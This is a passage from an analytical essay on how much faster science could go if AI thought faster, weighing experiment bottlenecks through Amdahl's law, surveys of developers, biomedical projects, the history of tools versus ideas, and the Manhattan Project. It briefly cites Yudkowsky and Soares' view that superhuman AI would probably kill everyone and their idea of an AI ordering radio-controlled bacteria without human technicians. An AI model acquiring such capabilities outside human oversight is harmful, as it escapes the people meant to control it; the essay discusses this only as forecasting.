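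Kokotajlo and Lifland have some evidence that choosing experiments well matters. They asked eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and better judgment about experiments accounted for 3.25 of that. Since companies already employ their best people, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a gain of about 2.5 from raising everyone to that level. An AI limited to skilled human judgment could achieve some of this gain. The two also guess that the best possible mind could choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than any human, but eight people's impressions of their colleagues can't show how far judgment could improve beyond the best of them.

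Kokotajlo and Lifland give a much lower figure for speed alone. If every researcher worked 30 times faster on the same computers, each would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thinking. Starting from informal polls, they guess that research would run at 40% of its normal pace with a tenth of the computing power, and at about 22% with a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% gives a speed-up of about seven times.

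The 40% guess fits very different speed-ups, depending on the elasticity. If the elasticity is 1, the speed-up is about 7.7 at 30 times human speed and 64 at 1,000 times. If it is 0.5, as in Amdahl's law, the speed-up is 5.1 at 30 times human speed and can never exceed six. The two sides could therefore agree about everything the polls measured and still disagree tenfold about the speed-up at 1,000 times human speed.

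The AI 2027 forecasters' revised model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gives computing power a larger role. It includes the computing power available for experiments as a separate input, which alone delays the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about a year. It also examines what happens if AI systems do all the research and improve only at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the median case, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before, so there is no runaway acceleration. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings get faster.

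### Thinking around slow experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, also expect the need for experiments to constrain AI only weakly. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare experiments to an hour spent in a shop, which getting there faster doesn't shorten. They accept that even a civilisation of very fast minds would sometimes wait for results, but they think the analogy exaggerates the problem because a clever mind can also shorten the time in the shop.

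Better thinking can sometimes make a test unnecessary, because earlier observations already contain the answer or a simulation is good enough. For example, some AI systems learn to control robots entirely in simulation. If a test is necessary, more thought may turn up a faster one that is just as reliable. Researchers could also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and combine the results, or use one complicated experiment to study several questions and do the difficult analysis needed to separate the answers afterwards.

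Averaging 100 unreliable tests gives a result ten times more precise than one test if the errors are random. But if every test is wrong in the same direction, for example because the compound affects mice differently from people, running more tests only makes the team more confident in the wrong answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building better equipment. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, an AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them, or one it could control by radio without waiting for human technicians. Creating these bacteria and checking that they worked would still require experiments. The last of their six suggestions is to design around an uncertainty instead of resolving it. An AI with ten plausible guesses could design a device that works whichever of them is true. They cite the GPS satellites, which engineers equipped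 to keep time with or without Einstein's corrections. This works when one design can cover all the possibilities, but a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient is allergic to a drug can't both give it and withhold it.

There is good evidence that people substitute thought for trials when trials are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that software engineers release half-working programs and fix what breaks, while space probe builders plan for years and fit as many instruments as they can into one launch. But they also test their hardware extensively on the ground, so their caution prevents failed launches more than it replaces experiments.

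Their historical example is less encouraging than they suggest. The Human Genome Project, which was to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years, using improved methods and equipment. This shows that intelligent people can find and remove bottlenecks, but finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is only 1.15 times as fast as planned, and the plan may already have allowed for some improvement.

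Yudkowsky had made a bolder claim about data in "That Alien Message", a 2008 short story. In the story, potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in our world, and the stars begin to flicker in patterns that encode pictures from another universe. The pictures arrive years apart, so people have a long time to study each one, and they work out much of the other universe's physics from very few pictures. Yudkowsky adds that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He doesn't claim that it would already prefer relativity to Newton's theory. The two theories' predictions for a falling apple differ by far less than a webcam could detect.

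### What existing data cannot settle

Thinking of a hypothesis and knowing that it is true are different achievements, and only the first can always be done from an armchair. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows why:

odds of A against B after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true)

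If two hypotheses predict all the existing data equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Thinking longer might reveal that one hypothesis is simpler or contradicts something already known, or that the two predict different results for some old measurement after all. If it reveals none of these, only new data can separate them.

Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off its predicted path, and observers found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions, so Le Verrier used much the same reasoning to propose another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it didn't exist. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

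Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the 1919 eclipse photographs that confirmed Einstein's theory weren't really necessary, because careful thinkers could already see from Mercury's orbit that he was right. In their view, the wait for an eclipse held up little real progress. This is a fair point about the photographs, but the evidence from Mercury existed only because generations of astronomers had measured the planet's position. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a society with spaceflight could have tested the theory in under a day with clocks on satellites, but nobody in 1915 could launch a satellite.

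Kelly's claim that the literature doesn't contain the answer to ageing can therefore be true of some questions and false of others. A fast mind could read all of the literature and find out which. For the questions that remain, it could still run far fewer experiments by choosing them well. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 ingredients is spoiling a product, and a test can show whether any chosen mixture contains it. Testing ingredients one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, while halving the remaining candidates with each test takes at most ten. No mind can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

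A floor of this kind also means that the elasticity can't stay at 1 or above however few experiments are run. At an elasticity of 2, the CES formula implies that a team doing four times as much thinking could match today's output with no experiments, which is impossible when the missing fact isn't in the existing data. The elasticity probably falls as experiments are cut. A wasteful research programme might replace most of its experiments with thinking, but once it reached the necessary minimum, more thinking would add almost nothing.

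## What share of research and engineering time is thinking?

To use Amdahl's law on a real project, you need its thought-bound share. Studies of working time usually count the hours people spend on each activity instead.

The share of working hours spent thinking can overstate how much faster thinking would speed up a project. Imagine a scientist who runs a 52-week study of a treatment. She spends seven weeks designing it and six weeks analysing and writing up the results, and nothing else happens during those 13 weeks. In the 39 weeks between, patients take the treatment and come in for tests. She spends almost half of her working time in those weeks reading and planning her next study, so thinking fills 60% of her working hours over the year. With a share of 0.6, Amdahl's formula gives a maximum speedup of 2.5 times. But the study's progress depends on her thinking in only 13 of the 52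 weeks, so *f* is 0.25 and the study can go at most 1.33 times as fast.

Counting hours can also understate the share of time that is thinking. If a plan needs ten hours of thought from a manager who can spare one hour a week, the project waits ten weeks for it. If she did all her thinking ten times faster, she could finish the plan in the first week.

### Diaries, logs, project histories and estimates

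In *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement*, Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994) had 13 developers of a large switching system keep a diary for a year. The developers noted their tasks and whether they were working on a given project, waiting for something or busy elsewhere. They worked on the project only 40% of the time, so the project took about 2.5 times as long as the work itself.

The thought-bound share could be higher or lower than 40%. It could be higher because the developers spent most of their time away from the project on other projects, and if faster thinking shortened those too, they would come back sooner. But some of the 40% was testing in a laboratory that they booked in blocks of four or eight hours, and faster thinking might not have shortened the tests.

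Diaries also miss short events. Perry and colleagues checked the diaries in their study by having a researcher watch seven developers for five days each. One developer's diary had a single entry, for design work, covering a day of nine to ten hours. The researcher's notes had 13 entries for the same day and showed only about five hours on that work. Developers also spent about 75 minutes a day in unplanned conversations and messages, which the diaries left out.

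Activity logs don't depend on memory, because software records what people do at their computers. *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) describes a study of thousands of developers who spent a quarter of their time on tests but thought they spent half. However, logs cover only what happens on the screen, so an idle keyboard looks the same in the log whether the developer is thinking hard or eating lunch.

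In *Prototyping A Process Monitoring Experiment*, Bradac, Perry and Votta used a lead engineer's log books and project notes to reconstruct 30 months of work on a new feature, from start to finish, and gave each working day one main state. The engineer was waiting on about 60% of the days, but two-thirds of this waiting was in a catch-all category that included holidays, training and other assignments. Waiting for specific things such as reviews, experts and laboratory time took up only 20% of all days, including 9% for reviews.

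The engineer was therefore working on 39% of all days, or 66% excluding the catch-all. Even if all of that work was thinking, the limit on the speed-up could be from 1.6 to 2.9 times. Waiting took up about 70% of the days spent on requirements but only a third of those spent on coding. Rainer, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, re-analysed the same diary and concluded that waiting was more common at the start of the project.

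A project history comes closer to measuring *f* than a record of someone's hours, because it shows when work stopped and why. But this one follows a single engineer, and colleagues may have moved the project forward while the engineer waited. A project history is also slow to produce and covers only one project.

The easiest way to estimate this share is to ask experienced people. In an interview on the website InformIT, the software engineer Grady Booch guessed that programmers spend 20 to 30% of their calendar time, at best, on their actual task. Watts Humphrey replied that engineers in organisations that didn't use his methods spent between three and 12 hours of a 40-hour week on project tasks. Such estimates can be badly wrong, even when people are judging their own work. Liang cites a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools made 16 experienced developers 19% slower, although the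 developers thought the tools had made them 20% faster.

### How software developers spend their week

Surveys suggest that developers spend only a small part of their week writing code. In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities over the previous five working days. Debugging and designing new systems, which are not in the table, took about 9% and 6% of their time. Only 8% of the 6,000 people invited completed the survey, which took place during a company-wide push on security. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) compares two surveys from the pandemic with earlier figures from Meyer and colleagues.

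| Developers | Coding | Meetings | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 484 at Microsoft, mid-2024 (Kumar and colleagues) | 11% | 12%, including other communication | 5% |
| Meyer and colleagues' sample, before the pandemic | 17% | 15% | 5% |
| Working from home, first survey | 18% | 8% | 5% |
| Working from home, second survey | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Other studies give very different figures, partly because they define the activities differently. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a finding that developers review code for 6.4 hours a week, which is 16% of a 40-hour week and three times the share in the table. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey in which developers spent more than 60% of their time on coding, but that included debugging and tidying up existing code. A field study that also tracked developers' use of web browsers and documents found that they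 spent 58% of their time working out what programs did.

If coding takes 11% of a developer's week, a tool that made coding instant but sped up nothing else would let them finish the same week's work only 1.12 times as fast. *Knowledge Activation* reports that AI tools saved survey respondents an average of 2.6 hours a week, or 6.5% of a 40-hour week.

A sped-up human-level AI would also be faster at design, debugging, code review and reading, which are all mostly thinking. Meetings would be faster too if everyone in them was equally fast. Most of a developer's hours look thought-bound, but these surveys can't show how much of a project's calendar time is thought-bound. Kumar and colleagues had no category for waiting, so a developer who answered emails during a long test would report the emails, even if the test was holding up the project. The difference between developers' hours and calendar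 time matters in practice. Liang cites data on more than 10,000 developers who wrote more code with AI while their companies delivered software no faster.

### Nine tasks in biomedical research

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much faster whole research projects could go. They divided a project into nine tasks: reviewing the literature, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval, running experiments, analysing data, interpreting results, writing the paper and getting it published. They classed running experiments as physical and the other eight tasks as cognitive.

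They then reviewed studies published up to March 2025 and collected 20 estimates of how much AI or automation speeds up such work. Most of the estimates were either below three times or far above it. They estimated from the lower group that the AI of the time could make both kinds of work about twice as fast, and from the higher group that future AI could speed up cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and physical ones by up to 25.

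Their formula is Amdahl's law with two speed-ups and a fixed amount of time. If a project is half cognitive and half physical, the cognitive half shrinks to 0.5% of the project's original time and the physical half to 2%. The project then takes 2.5% as long, which is 40 times faster. But if a tenth of the original time is fixed, perhaps because cells have to grow, and the rest is split equally, the project takes 12.25% as long, which is only about eight times faster.

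Hebenstreit and colleagues work through the example of a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work, three of which are fixed. The table shows the project's length in months.

| | Physical work as today | Physical work 2 times faster | Physical work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work as today | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
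| Cognitive work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The tenfold speed-up in the bottom right corner requires robots as well as fast thinking. With today's laboratories, thinking 100 times faster makes the project only about three times faster.

The evidence for the upper figures is weak. The 100-fold speed-up for cognitive work is based on three comparisons. One program wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes, while human editors had reported taking 10 to 40 hours. Another took five minutes to find which genes differed in activity between samples, a job for which two bioinformatics facilities reported 10 to 12 hours. In both cases, the human times came from separate sources, not from people doing the same task alongside the program.

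The third program completed computer-based research projects in about eight hours instead of seven to 14 weeks. That is 150 to 300 times faster counting every hour of those weeks, or 35 to 70 times faster counting only 40 hours a week. The first range is higher because it includes the time saved by working through nights and weekends, which isn't the same as thinking faster.

The physical estimates have similar problems. Three come from one protein-engineering project, which took six months instead of the usual six to 12, so the measured speed-up was one to two times. The two higher estimates, of up to 50 times, are what the project's researchers thought they could achieve with better planning or continuous operation. An estimate of 100 times comes from a PhD student's anecdote, and one of 90 times comes from a company that runs automated laboratories.

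Another estimate, of about 40 times, comes from a system that handled 16 samples in parallel and ran 688 experiments in eight days. It completed many more experiments a week, but each one may have taken as long as before. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that running more experiments is different from running each one faster, and that researchers probably publish mainly impressive results. They still consider the figures of 100 and 25 conservative, since some reported speed-ups are higher.

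They also surveyed eight senior researchers who had led or coordinated studies in journals such as *Nature* and *Immunity*. The researchers imagined repeating one of their own projects with very capable AI and robots that everyone used, including ethics committees and journal reviewers. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high an estimate, and seven of the eight thought the same about forming hypotheses. Seven also thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for running experiments. They were more optimistic about paperwork. Six of the seven who answered about ethics approval thought a 100-fold speed-up was plausible or too low, and six of the eight said the same about writing the paper.

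Some of their reasons were physical. One had needed blood samples from 200 people, and another had to measure an effect three months after a treatment. Other reasons involved people, such as co-authors who respond slowly. All eight thought the time the scientific community takes to adopt new tools would be at least a moderate limit.

One researcher's team spent 12 months running experiments to optimise the wrong thing. The researcher wasn't sure that a faster AI with human-level intellect would have avoided the mistake. The AI might have found the mistake sooner if it was visible in the early data, but it could equally have wasted money faster by running the wrong experiments day and night.

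The eight projects lasted 72 months on average, and cognitive tasks took 73% of that time. But this 73% includes ethics approval and publication, which count as thinking time only if the committees and reviewers are fast too. One study the paper cites found that peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review per round.

Excluding ethics approval and publication lowers the cognitive share to 51% and the maximum speed-up from faster thinking alone from 3.6 to 2.0 times. The share ranges from 39% to 78% across the eight projects, which gives maximum speed-ups of 1.6 to 4.5 times.

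Even 51% is only a rough guide to *f*. The survey required the nine durations to add up to the length of the project, so it couldn't record overlapping tasks. Months of "writing" may include weeks of waiting for co-authors, and months of running experiments may include time spent working out why one failed. We also can't infer the share in physics or civil engineering from eight successful biomedical projects.

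### When people still make the novel decisions

Liang's model, in which AI agents leave the novel decisions to people, divides work differently. In a task of *E* decisions, of which a fraction *ν* are novel, people have to specify what they want for each novel decision, check the agent's output, correct its errors and break the task into pieces. If each of these costs a fixed amount of effort per decision, total human effort H is:

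H = (*ν* + checking + correcting + dividing up) × *E*

The model assumes that decisions are independent, that each is either novel or routine, and that people have to inspect the output to check it. It also assumes that people know in advance what they want and that the agent doesn't learn during the task. In practice, automated tests can replace some of this inspection, and people often discover what they want only when they see a draft.

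Liang's numerical results come from simulations, not from observing people at work. In one, 30% of decisions are novel and each costs one unit of effort to specify. The agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. Checking costs 0.05 units per decision and fixing an error costs two. You can work out the expected effort by hand:

0.3 + 0.05 + 2 × (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.84 units per decision

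When 30% of decisions are novel, the effort in Liang's simulation is 0.841. At 80% it is 1.99, or about twice the effort of working without the agent. A more capable agent that catches most of its own errors lowers the 30% figure to 0.36. The simulations confirm the algebra, but Liang chose the fractions of novel decisions, so the results can't show how large those fractions are in real jobs.

The model is one way to explain Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in five to ten years. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is insight that has to come one step at a time, making the routine part instant would speed science up tenfold. But Liang counts running assays and screening compounds as routine, so this explanation requires almost instant laboratory work.

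A sped-up human-level AI could make the novel decisions itself. Liang estimates that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could get through a year of step-by-step insight in a few days. Liang leaves laboratory work, clinical trials, shipping and regulators out of the model and treats them as a separate bottleneck.

### Measuring a group's own share

A research group could estimate its own share by keeping a daily record of what each project, rather than each person, was waiting for. The developers Perry and colleagues studied needed only two or three minutes a day for their diaries, so this needn't take long. Order dates, instrument logs and submission records can help correct people's memories. It would help to keep the "other" category as small as possible, since it accounted for 41% of the days in the 30-month history.

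Suppose a group records 250 working days on one project.

| What the project was waiting for | Days |
|---|---|
| Someone in the group to read, decide, analyse or write | 90 |
| An experiment or a delivery | 100 |
| Reviewers and outside collaborators | 40 |
| The group to finish its analysis for another project | 20 |

If only the group's thinking speeds up, the times in the first and last rows shrink. The thought-bound share is 110 out of 250, or 0.44, so the project can go at most 1.8 times faster. If the reviewers and collaborators become equally fast, and their thinking was the only cause of the delay, the share rises to 0.6 and the limit to 2.5 times.

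The group should then redraw the timetable with the thinking shortened, because the critical path may have changed. It can also test the estimate by clearing people's other commitments for a month so they can spend twice as many hours on one project. This affects the schedule much as doubling their thinking speed would, so if the project moves no faster, something else was probably holding it up.

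## Has science advanced mainly through ideas or through tools?

A project diary records what delays existing work, but progress over decades also depends on where new projects come from. If most new fields open when someone builds an instrument that reveals things nobody has seen, fast thinkers will soon learn what they can from today's observations and then have to wait for the next instrument. They could open many new fields without waiting if most come from reinterpreting old facts.

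### Kuhn, Galison, Price and Dyson

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, is the best-known writer on the side of ideas. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described long periods in which scientists solve puzzles within a shared theory, interrupted by revolutions in which a new theory replaces the old one. *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor* (Galison, 1988) explains that Kuhn and his allies were reacting against the logical positivists, philosophers of the 1920s who thought that observations accumulate steadily while theories come and go. Kuhn's side replied that theories shape what people observe, so a change of theory changes the observations too. Even so, Kuhn's revolutions need data, because they begin with observations that the old theory can't explain.

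The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave theory an even larger role. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, and in 1913 Niels Bohr explained it with his model of the atom. In a passage that Galison quotes, Lakatos claims that science would hardly have been delayed without Balmer, because theorists would have derived the formula anyway. If Lakatos was right, a fast enough theorist could have skipped some of the measuring. But Bohr recalled that everything became clear when he saw Balmer's formula. His model also relied on the atomic nucleus, which Ernest Rutherford had inferred from experiments only two years earlier.

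Galison divides physics into three partly independent traditions of theory, experiment and instrument-building. Each has its own breaks, usually at different times from the others, so he compares them to overlapping bricks in a wall. Any of them can lead for a while. When experimenters discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s, theorists had almost nothing to say about them. In the same decade, string theorists flourished with no clear prospect of an experiment. In *Trading Zone*, Galison describes his book *Image and Logic*, a history of particle detectors, as an attempt to show how partial a theory-centred view of physics must be.

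Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, put more weight on tools. Price (1984) argued in *The science/technology relationship, the craft of experimental science* that new laboratory techniques often come from craft rather than theory, and that they open up both new science and new technology. The telescope fits this description. Dutch spectacle makers developed it without a theory of how it worked, and Galileo then used it to see moons around Jupiter that nobody had predicted.

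In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson counted seven major scientific revolutions driven by ideas in 500 years, associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud, Einstein and quantum mechanics, and about twenty driven by tools. By this count, ideas drove about a quarter of the revolutions. The count is only a rough guide because it depends on Dyson's judgment of which revolutions were major and what drove them.

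His description of the difference is more useful here than his count. *Transforming Technologies for Biology and Medicine in the 21st Century* opens with his remark that idea-driven revolutions explain old things in new ways, while tool-driven ones discover new things that need explaining. Explaining old things requires only thought and existing records, so it could speed up almost as much as thinking does. New tools also give thinkers more to explain, but if they could explain each batch of discoveries within days, the field would advance only as quickly as people could build tools and collect data with them.

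Dyson's *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (2012) presented Kuhn as the champion of ideas and Galison as the champion of tools. He concluded that both pictures are true but incomplete, in a passage that *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) reproduces. "Champion of tools" doesn't suit Galison very well, since his 1988 paper explicitly rejects replacing the primacy of theory with technological determinism.

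### Counting major discoveries

Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has made much larger counts. In *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss 2024), he collected 761 major discoveries. They are all 533 that won Nobel Prizes in science from 1901 to 2022, and 228 more from seven books that list the greatest scientists or discoveries. He classified each discovery by what its main publication described.

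| What the publication reported | Share of the 761 discoveries |
|---|---|
| Observation | 94% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 81% |
| An experiment | 75% |
| All three | 71% |
| Neither observation nor experiment | 6% |

Krauss's classification doesn't record whether the data were new, so the 6% can't be read as the share of discoveries that pure thought can make. Krauss counts Einstein's 1905 work on the photoelectric effect as non-experimental, although it explained effects that other people had measured. The discovery of DNA's structure counts as observational because it used Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images, but James Watson and Francis Crick did much of their part by reasoning and building models once they had those images. To work out how much a faster mind would have helped, you'd need to know how long the necessary data had been available before someone understood them.

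Krauss also finds that every Nobel-winning discovery used a sophisticated method or instrument. But he counts mathematics and statistics as methods, so even Roger Penrose's proof about black holes qualifies, though it involved no observation or experiment. With a definition this broad, probably any modern discovery would qualify. Statistical methods alone contributed to 62% of all the discoveries.

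A later study, *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025), traces the origins of more than 350 fields and concludes that they consistently emerged from a new method or tool. New microscopes, spectrometers, X-ray devices and statistical techniques each made more than ten fields possible. About a quarter of the fields are themselves the study of a method, such as laser physics or econometrics, so they could hardly have had any other origin. According to *Predictable serendipity* (2026), scientists reported a lucky moment in about one in six major discoveries, but they were often using a powerful new tool for the first time, and others with the same tool could have found the same thing.

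These studies show that tools are necessary for most discoveries, but every discovery also required someone to think. A count of discoveries that involved a new idea might come just as close to 100%. To learn whether tools or ideas were scarcer, researchers would also need to count the tools that went unused for lack of a good idea and the ideas that couldn't be tested for lack of a tool. Nobel Prizes are a poor source for untested ideas, because committees usually want evidence that a theory is right before they reward it. Ideas can also lead to tools, since people often build an instrument to test a theory.

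AcademicJobs, a website for university staff, describes another study in which Krauss used regressions and natural comparisons to argue that new tools cause discoveries. By its account, the gap between a tool and the discovery it enabled averaged 30 years in the 1800s, while 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. If people already exploit new tools this quickly, faster thinking could save only a few years on many discoveries. But the gap might also have shrunk because scientists now use many more tools at once, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is new. The data also leave out discoveries that existing tools would allow but nobody has made.

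### Relativity, the Higgs boson and proteins

Einstein's general theory of relativity is probably the best example of an advance made through thought. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and by November 1915 he had turned this idea into a complete theory of gravity. He needed a kind of geometry that mathematicians had published decades earlier, and a friend, Marcel Grossmann, pointed him to it. He also relied on earlier measurements, including those of Mercury's orbit, but did not have to wait for a new instrument. At 30 times human speed, these eight years of work would have taken just over three months.

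The tests took longer. Astronomers confirmed in 1919 that the Sun bends starlight as the theory predicts. Thinking took up about 70% of the time between Einstein's first insight and that test, so faster thinking alone would have sped up the work by at most about 3.3 times. Einstein predicted gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, in 1916, but nobody detected them until 2015. Krauss (2026) explains in *Discovery tools* that this required detectors thousands of kilometres apart that could measure a change in distance of a ten-thousandth of a proton's width. Faster thinking would have produced the prediction sooner, but most of the century passed before anyone could build such detectors.

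The Higgs boson is a better example for Kelly's argument that physicists need colliders. In 1964 Peter Higgs and several others proposed a way for elementary particles to acquire mass, which implied that an undiscovered particle existed. The theory didn't fix the particle's mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range. They announced its discovery in 2012, using data from the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If the original idea took a year, it occupied about 2% of the 48 years between proposal and discovery. Designing the collider and its detectors also took a great deal of thought, so the true thought-bound share is higher, but physicists could not have confirmed that the particle existed by thinking more about the theory.

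Meanwhile, theorists worked out alternatives that also fitted the existing data. Like the string theorists, fast thinkers could go on producing ideas for a very long time with no way to tell which were right. This is perhaps a more realistic danger than running out of ideas.

Protein structure prediction depended on both data and thought. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and measuring the shape of a single protein could take years. In 1971, biologists set up a shared archive of measured structures, which held seven. By 2020 it held about 170,000, and researchers had used them to train AlphaFold to predict protein shapes. National Geographic's *The biggest scientific breakthroughs of the last 25 years* reports that AlphaFold's accuracy approaches that of experiments.

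A fast mind in 1971 could not have learned the patterns AlphaFold did from only seven structures. By the 2010s it might have found a similar method a few years sooner than people did, although it would also have needed powerful computers. Experimenters had mostly measured the structures to study particular proteins, and had accumulated enough data for a much more general discovery without planning to. The data also limited what AlphaFold could learn, because the archive mainly records finished shapes and contains much less information about how a protein moves as it folds.

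### Undiscovered public knowledge

Published data may already contain other discoveries. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described what he called "undiscovered public knowledge", published facts that nobody has put together. If one group of papers shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, someone who reads both can suggest that A affects C, but specialists often read only one.

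Swanson's example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress narrows the blood vessels in the fingers until they turn white. Some papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood and platelets that clumped together easily. Others, which Raynaud's researchers hardly ever cited, reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson found the connection by reading both sets of papers, without any new instrument, and suggested that fish oil might help. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not those whose Raynaud's was caused by another condition.

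An AI system from Google made a similar connection in 2025. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. They put the question to the system, and two days later its top suggestion matched their result. Penadés said that every part of the answer had already been published separately. The researchers knew the suggestion was right because they had already done the experiments, but a group starting from the suggestion would still have had to test it.

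Nobody knows how many such connections remain. In *Philippe Aghion*, an interview on the Nobel Prize website, the economist says that new ideas often come from recombining old ones and that AI can recombine many more. A million papers can form about 500 billion pairs, far too many for people to examine, but nearly all of them will be useless. A fast reader would need to rank the rest well, because each promising treatment needs its own trial. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) discusses machine-learning systems that suggest hypotheses and experiments, and raises concerns about letting them help set science's agenda. If laboratories spent months testing the top suggestions, a wrong ranking could waste that time.

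### Tools that come from thinking

Inventing tools also takes thought, so fast thinkers may still have plenty to do even if science has advanced mainly through tools. In a 2026 study, Krauss examined ten of the tools behind the most Nobel-winning discoveries and found that their inventors usually began with a fault in an existing tool. Arne Tiselius, for example, developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, because the centrifuges of his day could not separate proteins well enough.

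Six of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices, although these figures mostly cover materials. Modern statistics, one of science's most widely used tools, is the extreme case. It is almost entirely a product of thought, since Ronald Fisher developed it with little more than a calculator. Another of the ten is PCR, which copies tiny samples of DNA millions of times. Kary Mullis thought of it in 1983, when most of the ingredients had been available for years. A faster thinker might have had the idea sooner, but Mullis and his colleagues still needed about two years to make it work and publish it.

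Ernst Ruska had to build and improve the lenses of his electron microscope repeatedly before it worked. Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, but physicists eventually needed a 27-kilometre tunnel to find the Higgs boson. A list of ten great successes also leaves out the inventors who had equally good ideas for cheap tools that didn't work, and who may also have needed months in a workshop to learn that they didn't.

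Nature's *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), a review of Krauss's book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), suggests that helping to design instruments might be AI's most important contribution to science. Design would be easiest to speed up for methods of analysis, which a computer can often test on existing data, and hardest for machines that take years to build. A fast designer might still save some of those years by finding a smaller machine that researchers could use to answer the same question.

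## What set the pace in crash programmes?

Most projects are short of money or people, so it is hard to tell which delays would have remained with a bigger budget. It is easier to tell in a crash programme, where a government puts one goal ahead of almost everything else, hires the best people it can find and pays for several approaches at once. If a step still takes months, more money probably wouldn't have shortened it much, and we can ask whether faster thinking would have. Historians and engineers have documented the Manhattan Project, the Covid-19 vaccines and the engines of the Apollo Moon rocket well enough for a rough answer.

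### The Manhattan Project

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 to build an atomic bomb, and tested one 35 months later. The project had cost $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). About 80% of this went on the plants that produced enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. Wellerstein describes running these plants as the project's main job from early 1944. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, gets most of the attention in popular accounts, but it took only 4% of the money and employed a couple of thousand people at most, out of about 130,000.

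The physicists began with a fairly simple bomb, the gun design, and hoped it would work with either uranium or plutonium. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors would not work in it, so they had to develop a much harder design, implosion, for the plutonium.

| Date | Bomb design | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1943 | Los Alamos opens | Builders start work on the plants |
| July 1944 | Los Alamos drops the gun design for plutonium and concentrates on implosion | Hanford has not yet started its first reactor |
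| February 1945 | Los Alamos completes the uranium gun design | Hanford's first plutonium reaches Los Alamos |
| May 1945 | The uranium bomb is ready except for its uranium | Oak Ridge is still enriching uranium |
| July 1945 | The army tests the plutonium bomb on the 16th | The last uranium parts are ready about a week later |

The uranium design was finished about five months before there was enough uranium to use it, so faster thinking about the design would have saved no time.

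Implosion was a real design bottleneck that occupied much of the laboratory for a year. Some of that year went on experiments and making parts, but even if all of it had been thinking that a fast mind could have skipped, the army could not have tested a plutonium bomb before it had plutonium. The first delivery from Hanford arrived 161 days before the test, so an instant design would have saved at most 161 of the project's 1,068 days. That makes *f* no more than 0.15 and limits the speed-up to 1.18 times. The true saving would have been smaller, because the first delivery was far too small for a bomb.

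Faster thinking about the plants might have helped more, since both bombs depended on them. Builders started on one enrichment plant before researchers had a working version of a key component, so part of the wait for uranium was for researchers to solve that problem. But ideas alone would not have produced the material. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that the bomb had needed scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein argues that German scientists, despite several mistakes, were not too far behind in understanding the physics, but that Germany never came close to building an industry to apply it.

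### Cost share and time share

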